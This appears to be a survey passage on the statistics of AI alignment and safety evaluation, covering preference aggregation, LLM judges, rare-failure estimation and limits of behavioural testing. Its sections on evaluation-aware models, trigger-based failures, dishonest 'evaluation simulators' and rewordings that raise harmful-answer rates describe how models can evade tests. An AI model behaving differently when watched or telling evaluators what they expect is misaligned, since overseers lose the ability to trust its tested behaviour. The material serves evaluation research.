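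For example, suppose two types prefer A by 1 and a third prefers B by 3. The average gap favours B, but A gets 50.3% of all choices. A gets only 27% of the unanimous choices, which correctly favours B, but the three types agree only 9% of the time. With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that every convergent loss of this kind must discard the disagreements. A developer who wants to use all the data can fit a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards.

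In their test with three simulated types of user, who preferred answers of different lengths, the new loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The improvement required extra labels, because they repeatedly sampled choices for each pair until all three types agreed.

Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three answers, reveal the whole distribution of preferences under certain structural conditions. Response times may carry information about the strength of preferences. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open which aggregate of preferences developers should aim for and when sparse, conflicting comparisons determine it.

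### Majority winners

An evaluator could look for a Condorcet winner, the answer that would beat every other answer in a one-on-one majority vote, instead of using utilities. There may not be one, even if every person ranks the answers consistently. With three answers, the result depends on the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in each of the three pairs.

| Population | Prefer a to b | Prefer b to c | Prefer c to a | Majority winner |
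|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 60% | 55% | None |
| Second | 45% | 45% | 10% | None |
| Equal mixture | 57.5% | 52.5% | 32.5% | a |

A majority winner is an option that beats each of the others in a pairwise vote, and some populations have none. Suppose that in one population a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that in a second population each of these results is reversed. Neither population has a winner, but a can beat both b and c when the two are mixed equally, if its wins have larger margins than its losses. A penalty that made "none" the best report for each population would also make it the best report for the mixture, where the correct answer is a. No penalty can therefore always reward an honest report of the majority winner when "none" is a possible answer. The shares of people who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a are elicitable, so an auditor can score reports of these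 three shares and work out the winner from them.

Close votes need a lot of data. A share of 52.5% is within the usual margin of error of 50% until there are about 1,500 comparisons of b and c. Whether a winner exists also has no unbiased estimator, because the answer changes abruptly when a share crosses 50%.

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, since it puts all answers on one scale. In the first population, if the three answers are equally common as alternatives, it would rank answer a first, although 55% of people prefer c to a. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. For this population, that mix is 2/7 a, 1/7 b and 4/7 c. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when there is a majority winner, the method always chooses that answer.

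### How far the result can fall short of the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where a higher β means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

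(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning achieves this bound. For RLHF without a penalty for differing from the original model, the paper proves only that the distortion is at most the square of the bound, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
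| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about strength of preference. To see why no method can do better, suppose β is 5 and 19.9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data can't identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.199, about two and a half times the 0.080 of the others.

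The penalty for differing from the original model can make RLHF much worse. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people mostly compare each of two answers, a and b, with a third answer, c, which the original model almost never produces. The rewards of a and b then depend on how often people prefer each to c, and the better of the two gets the lower reward. The penalty keeps the chat model from producing c often, so the model mostly produces the worse of a and b. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in this setting, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

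The results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits the Bradley-Terry formula to users' choices between answers from two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues note that the top-ranked model could have much lower average utility than another model on the list. They also warn that the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs of models users see, and that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

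These are worst cases, and actual losses may be far smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once by letting the answers depend on group membership. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with the same mix of coffees for everyone.

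### When a reward model contradicts everyone

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model should score the preferred answer higher. This always happens when each answer has its own reward, because the unanimous favourite then has the higher Borda score. Real reward models instead calculate scores from an answer's features, which removes the guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are linear in fixed features, a model trained with any loss in a broad class, including the Bradley-Terry loss, sometimes ranks a unanimous pair the wrong way round. The model can also fail to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

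In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with an example that needs only one person. Each answer has two features, and the person's utility is the second feature plus half the first.

| Answer | Features | Person's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

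The rewards are fitted by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss over all three comparisons, with the squares of the two feature weights constrained to sum to 1. Answer a differs from the others mostly in the first feature, so giving that feature nearly all the weight improves the fit on two of the three comparisons. It also wrongly ranks b above c, but this adds little to the loss because b and c are so similar. With one person and no limit on the weights, the weights could grow until every pair was ranked correctly. Disagreement between several people has much the same effect as a limit, because large reward gaps increase the loss on pairs where people disagree.

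Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable bounds on their parameters. They restore the guarantee for linear rewards, under further assumptions, if the compared answers differ by the same amount and equally often in every direction. Such a dataset is idealized, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs of answers people compare.

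Ge and colleagues instead change the rule to one that builds a ranking from majority votes, respects every unanimous preference, and always returns a ranking that some linear reward can produce. Unanimity is rare among large groups of people, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider the unanimity guarantee more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An auditor with the labels for each principle can check a reward model by listing the pairs on which all the labels agree and counting how many the model ranks in the opposite order.

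## Quantities that test data do not determine

However many people choose between pairs of answers, their choices may not reveal average utility. Several quantities that matter for AI safety have the same problem, and no choice of estimator or penalty can fix it. Suppose that in two possible states of the world the evaluator's data have distributions G₁ and G₂, and the quantity of interest has values T₁ and T₂. The data do not determine the quantity if

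G₁ = G₂ but T₁ ≠ T₂.

An estimator uses only the data, so its estimates have the same distribution in both states. Any estimate t satisfies |t − T₁| + |t − T₂| ≥ |T₁ − T₂|, so in at least one state the average error is at least half of |T₁ − T₂|, however large the sample. A scoring function doesn't help either, because each forecast has the same expected penalty in both states.

### A judge with unknown errors

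As with attack success rates, the share r of answers that a judge flags averages TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p). Here p is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives the correction

p = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that it is unbiased if the evaluator knows both error rates.

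For example, suppose 10 answers in 100,000 are failures, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. It flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 99,990 good answers, so the failure rate appears to be 109 per 100,000. The correction brings this back to 10 per 100,000.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the FPR. The same 109 flags could come from a model that never fails and a judge with an FPR of 0.109%, or from a model that fails 66 times per 100,000 and a judge with an FPR of 0.05%. Measuring the FPR with a standard error of 5 per 100,000, half the true failure rate, would require labeling about 400,000 good answers. The TPR matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be about 11 per 100,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR is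 close to the FPR, because it divides by their difference.

If the judge's error rates are completely unknown, its flags contain no information about the failure rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this by considering a judge that flags good answers and failures equally often. Such a judge would flag the same share of answers whether the true failure rate was 0% or 100%. A method that always returns an interval, and whose 95% intervals are valid for every possible judge, must therefore return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. Assuming that the judge flags failures at least as often as good answers doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

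Limits on the judge's error rates also limit the possible failure rate. If the TPR is at least a and the FPR is at most b, the failure rate lies between (r − b)/(1 − b) and r/a. In the example, if the judge catches at least 90% of failures and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of good answers, the failure rate is between 9 and 121 per 100,000.

### Checking judges against each other or against people

Three judges can reveal their own error rates without any human labels, if each is better than chance and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Three judges can produce eight patterns of flags, whose probabilities sum to 1, so the evaluator observes seven free numbers. That is enough to solve for three TPRs, three FPRs and the failure rate. (The solution breaks down if the failure rate is exactly 0% or 100%.)

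Language models probably don't meet the independence condition, since they learn from similar data. When judges share mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

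A judge's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of task records but only 18–48% among the longest. Suppose an evaluator measures a judge's accuracy as 90% on both successes and failures, then applies the judge to a slower agent, where it still recognises 90% of failures but only 60% of successes. If the agent's true success rate is 50%, correcting with the original error rates gives 31%. In the paper's simulation with four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 25 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs.

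They recommend random human audits. A person labels each case with a known probability φ, and the evaluator estimates the failure rate by averaging

m + (R/φ)(y − m)

over all cases. Here m is a prediction based on the judge's verdict, y is the human label, and R is 1 if a person labelled the case and 0 otherwise. Because R/φ averages 1, the prediction m cancels out on average, and the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is. A good judge only makes it more precise. In the simulation, audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

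For rare failures, people can check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, they would check 109 flagged answers per 100,000 and find 9 real failures. If they also checked 30,000 unflagged answers and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the judge misses at most about 10 failures per 100,000 answers. The true rate would then be roughly between 9 and 19 per 100,000, ignoring sampling error in the flagged answers.

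### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Even perfect labels describe only what a model did during the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what an evaluator can infer when a model might behave differently outside the test.

In this framework, an evaluation is a finite procedure that can produce only a limited set of conversations, while a hypothesis about a model specifies how it would behave in every possible conversation. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being evaluated. The signal could be as simple as a typical phrase in the instructions, and the model need not understand what a test is. Two different hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable if they imply the same distribution of evaluation results. An evaluation can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis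 implies the same distribution.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only in the evaluation's limited set of conversations.
- The possible hypotheses include models that respond to the signal.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every conversation in the evaluation but differ on others.

No behavioural test of this kind can show which of those two hypotheses is true. The probability of a test conversation depends on the evaluator's messages, the signal and the model's replies. Each reply has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every test conversation does too.

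The theorem depends almost entirely on its last assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. It would hold even for models that do not respond to the signal, because any finite test leaves out some conversations. Evaluation awareness makes this gap more dangerous, because a model that responds to the signal could behave well in every test and badly in most real use.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails were always present in testing but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

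Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. It made no errors on new prompts. But with reworded instructions, it printed the right label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and usually printed neither label. The experiment shows that a model can meet the theorem's assumptions, but an evaluator could have exposed this model by rewording the instructions.

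The problem can arise even when the test data are not identical. Suppose a model fails only when a certain trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts but in 10% of real ones. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error in such cases. In this example, the bound implies that for any estimator of the deployment failure rate, there is a possible model for which the estimator's average error is at least 2.2 percentage points. A million test prompts would almost certainly include the trigger, but the evaluator would still need to know how common it is in real use.

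### How evaluators could tell the difference

An evaluator can make tests look more like real use and measure how often the model recognises them. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less information a model gets about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. For example, suppose half of a set of conversations are tests, and the best possible method of guessing which ones are tests is right 55% of the time. The failure rates in testing and deployment can then differ by at most 10 percentage points. That limit is too loose to be useful for rare failures. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 per 100,000 would require the best possible method to be right no more than 50.005% of the time.

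A probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger is active, could also help. Srivastava shows that if the evaluator has samples from deployment and knows the probe's error rates, the correction for judge error also works for the probe. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, Srivastava's formula gives about 1.5 million samples as enough to estimate deployment risk to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, though fewer might be enough.

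The probe's error rates are hard to learn. An evaluator can measure them on models deliberately trained to respond to a known trigger, but the rates may differ for a model that developed such behaviour by itself. Using internal evidence therefore replaces an assumption about how the model behaves outside the test with one about how well the probe works on a new model. The second assumption may be easier to support, because the evaluator can try the probe on many models with known triggers.

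Santos-Grueiro's theorem also doesn't establish how likely the harmful hypothesis is. Evidence about the kinds of behaviour training usually produces could make it very unlikely, even if the test results can't rule it out.

### What a model believes

A developer might want to know how often a model says something it believes is false. This is hard to measure when people can't check the answer themselves. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu used the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the related problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe.

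*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which give whatever the model considers most probable. In the paper's setting, an evaluator rewards the model when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. A model could earn this reward by being honest, or by predicting what the evaluator would say. The paper calls a model that predicts the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator.

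Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, but always misses a certain kind of bug. A model that can recognise the bug can also learn that the engineer will miss it, and get more reward by calling the code correct. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can see, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions on the environment, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that earns the highest possible expected reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. For example, if the engineer mislabels a random 10% of the code, the most probable label is still the true one.

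The second theorem shows that perfect feedback in training doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong on some other questions. The honest model and the evaluation simulator then get the same reward in training. If the training method could produce either of two equally capable models, it may produce the simulator.

A suitable scoring rule exists for questions with finitely many possible answers. A reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other makes the most probable answer the best one to give. But if nobody can observe the correct answer, the developer can't apply this rule and can only reward agreement with the evaluator.

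The second theorem rules out certainty that a model is honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Training might favour honest models, for example if answering honestly is easier to learn than predicting the evaluator. A developer would need evidence of this beyond the rewards. Both theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the problem of translating between different concepts.

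Better feedback could distinguish the honest model from some simulators. A developer could plant bugs that the engineer would miss and reward the model for reporting them. A model that predicts the engineer's answers would then lose reward, but one that predicts the developer's answers would not. The theorem applies again if the developer would be wrong on other questions.

The theorems cover only feedback based on behaviour, so they would not apply to direct evidence of the model's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for such evidence with interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, but leave this to future work. A probe for beliefs would also need checking, and the most informative checks use questions that the evaluator gets wrong but whose answers the developer knows. On questions that the evaluator answers correctly, a probe that detects the model's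 beliefs gives the same results as one that detects its prediction of the evaluator's answer.

### Safety as a hidden score

Some researchers summarize a model's results across many tests with a hidden score. They use item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each test prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates models of different ability. The probability of a safe answer is

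σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The ability score has meaning only within this formula. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. They could even stretch the scale unevenly and change the curve to match, without changing any predicted probability. So the test data can't show that one model is twice as safe as another, or that equal differences in ability are equally important.

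Test data can show whether one safety score is enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but cautioned that the names only summarize which benchmarks go together. Models that did well on two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A single safety score therefore depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to each kind of mistake.

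Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that even one benchmark, HarmBench, needed more than one score. They fitted models to part of the results from 81 language models and predicted the rest. The best version with one score had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for three scores and 0.255 for seven. These results are evidence against a single score but hardly distinguish three from seven. The number of scores also affected comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models matched on the single score still differed significantly on 13 prompts, while matching them on three separate scores left only one such prompt.

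Item response models can also help detect behaviour that changes during tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were cautious only on certain prompts, which produced unlikely patterns such as passing hard prompts while failing easy ones. A statistical check flagged at least 90% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When models were cautious on every prompt, the check flagged only 35%, because their answers looked like those of a model that really is more cautious. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier ability score raised detection to at least 94% in all cases. The earlier score must come from a time when the model was behaving normally, and the experiment did not include models trained to avoid detection.

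## Experiments that estimate rare failures by reweighted sampling

Data determine the failure rate on a specified distribution, but measuring a rare failure can take a huge number of draws. As with Haldane's method, the relative error depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. An evaluator needs about 100 failures for a relative error of 10% and about 10,000 for 1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, for which a relative error of 10% takes 10 million draws. A relative error of 1% would take a billion.

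### Weighting each draw

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in the distribution of interest, Q(x) its probability in the distribution the evaluator samples from, and h(x) equal to 1 if the case fails and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

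p = Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q, in which each failure counts with weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The evaluator therefore draws n cases from Q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased for any n, provided that Q gives some probability to every case that can occur under P and fail. Plain sampling is unbiased too (by the polynomial condition, one case is enough), so the only reason to reweight is to reduce the variance, which is

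p(w̄ − p)/n,

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur under P. In plain sampling every weight is 1, and the formula becomes the familiar p(1 − p)/n.

For example, suppose 0.1% of prompts ask about drug doses, and a model fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%. If the evaluator makes dose questions half of the sample, each dose question gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% then requires about 1,900 prompts, compared with about a million under plain sampling.

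The ideal Q would contain only failures, in the same proportions as under P. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing p, but the variance shrinks as Q gets closer to it.

Reweighted sampling can miss a kind of failure that the evaluator didn't think of. Suppose the model in the example also fails on one in 10,000 of the other prompts, which doubles the true rate to 0.02%. An evaluator who draws only dose questions will get 0.01% however large the sample, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem. Drawing half of the sample from the other prompts makes the estimate unbiased, but a sample of 1,900 prompts still has a 91% chance of containing no failure of the second kind. The estimate is then usually close to 0.01%, half the true rate. In the other 9% of samples, a single failure with a weight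 of 2 typically pushes the estimate to almost six times the true rate.

### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began research on this problem in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words. A "failure" occurred when the model's top prediction for the next token was a chosen target token. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

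Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that favour the target, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together. A third method split the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones without searching for inputs that produce the target.

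Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which is the Bregman function with φ(x) = −log x. The penalty depends only on the ratio p/q, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on the others. The table gives the average penalty, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single number for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
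| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. An estimate gets a penalty of 1.5 if it is 11 times too high or about 4 times too low. The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy. Many raw estimates were zero, which carries an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice.

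The zero estimates came from searches that found no input producing the target. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of the probability. This is one reason they remained interested in activation-based methods, even though these did worse in the experiment.

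### Rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) turned to models that people use. They fixed the prompt instead of sampling it, and estimated the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer is harmful. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks.

Their first experiment showed that checking one answer per request can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one. For the other four models, the share after 10,000 answers ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. Llama-3.1-8B at first looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but after about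 1,000 answers per request it had given them to more.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer labeled "harmful", even if the model never failed.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of each model altered to fail more often. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the sampling model would. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the answers less like the original model's, which raises the variance. They chose the strength automatically, using a tenth of the requests. Their sampling models could also blend in the original model's probabilities, so that they could produce any answer the original might give.

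The weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 weighted answers, whereas 500 plain answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time. They also tested two models on leading questions designed to invite flattery or made-up facts. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain ones at every sample size, and their advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

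The check against plain sampling is weak for the rarest failures. If exactly one of the 10,000 answers drawn by plain sampling for a request is a failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, this would exclude about 90% of requests, and the plain estimate for the rest would be at least ten times too high. Some of the weighted estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low for 10,000 answers to confirm.

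The cheaper estimates made it possible to study wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but plain sampling confirmed the overall pattern. With 100 fresh answers each, the original wordings of 100 requests drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B 11% of the time, and the worst rewordings did so 61% of the time. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the request in general. (Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst rate among unseen requests.)

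### Rare errors across many versions of a problem

Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and measured how often three models got a random version wrong. They used nine problem templates, each with about 100,000 versions. Each model answered a version several times and counted as failing if the majority vote among its answers was wrong or tied.

The errors were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns automatically. It starts by sampling all versions equally, shifts probability towards the names and numbers that appear in the failures, and repeats this ten times. They then mixed the resulting distribution with the original, giving the original a share λ of 10% to 50%.

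This mixing limits how much the variance can grow if the search misses something. Q is at least λ times P everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling. With λ = 0.5, the number of samples needed roughly doubles at worst.

Kim and colleagues estimated error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% with relative errors near 1%, using up to a million samples. On one template with 16 answers per vote, the estimated error rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As ordinary accuracy scores, all three would round to 99.9% or 100%.

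In most cases, plain sampling needed a few times as many samples as this method to get an equally narrow confidence interval. The ratio was highest, at 156, for Gemini on a template where one number accounted for most errors. It was close to 1 on another template, where Gemini's errors were more common and more spread out.

To check the intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and compared the results with a reference value based on a billion draws. Those draws came from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per version, so the reference is very precise for the pool but could be inaccurate for new answers. They reported only settings in which the 99% intervals contained the reference value in at least 98 of the 100 repeats, a selection that someone who didn't know the true rate could not make.

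### Reaching a rare event in steps

A different approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If every answer longer than 20,000 tokens is also longer than 1,000, the probability of exceeding 20,000 is the probability of exceeding 1,000 times the probability of exceeding 20,000 among answers that exceed 1,000. With more steps, the formula is

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | Fₘ₋₁),

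where each event contains the next. Estimating each factor is easy if none of them is small.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to very long answers and to answers that repeat themselves endlessly. They tested ten open models and, for long answers only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe results. The least severe of those 100 results becomes the first threshold. The procedure then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the result below the threshold. It repeats these steps until at least a tenth of the current prompts reach the target.

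For one Nemotron model, the first two thresholds were 637 and 1,267 tokens. Among prompts beyond the second, 93% led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%.

The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the failure gets rarer. Reaching a probability of one in a million would take six factors of 0.1 and about 5,500 prompts. If all the draws in each step were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million prompts to match it. But each new prompt is a modified version of an old one, so the draws are not independent and the actual error would be larger.

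Eshra and colleagues say their method can work with as few as 200 queries, but this applies only to common events. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour, they stopped and reported that share, which is plain sampling. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The other tests took 1,900 to 3,700 queries, and many of those estimates were around 1%, where plain sampling with the same number of queries would also have worked fairly well. The method's advantage is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Its estimated probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens was 0.034%, so 3,700 plain queries would have produced only about one such answer.

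The figures also depend on an unusual source of prompts. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens that a formula generated from random numbers and the vocabulary of a "surrogate" language model. Using a different surrogate changed the Nemotron estimate from 0.93% to 54.5%. The safety filter used by Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues write that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence", though the results can be used to compare models on the same prompts.

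The method can also miss failures. It needs a graded measure of severity, and it works best when moderately bad results help the search find very bad ones. If a rare phrase triggered endless output but similar phrases had no effect on length, the sampling steps could move away from that phrase, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error.

### Checking estimates when brute force is noisy

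The four experiments estimate different probabilities, so their sample sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What is random | What is fixed | Access needed | Brute-force check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input tokens | Target token, input format | Model internals | 4.3 billion inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | Prompt | Model weights | 10,000 answers per prompt |
| Kim and colleagues | Problem version, answers | Template | Queries, correct answers | A billion draws from stored answers |
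| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt (and answer, for the two closed models) | Surrogate, severity threshold | Queries | Plain sampling in four cases |

Eshra and colleagues ran the nested procedure five times in each of their four checks. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at probabilities lower than those the checks covered.

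Even 4.3 billion inputs are too few to give accurate reference probabilities for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times, so its reference probability would have a relative error of 48%. For a token with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the error would be 15%.

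Parulekar and Liu used the benchmark to test a nested-event method that works on a model's activations instead of its prompts. They also replaced Wu and Hilton's penalty with a family of consistent scoring functions that stay finite when an estimate is zero, so the estimates don't need adjusting first. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The nested method was less biased, though its estimates varied more.

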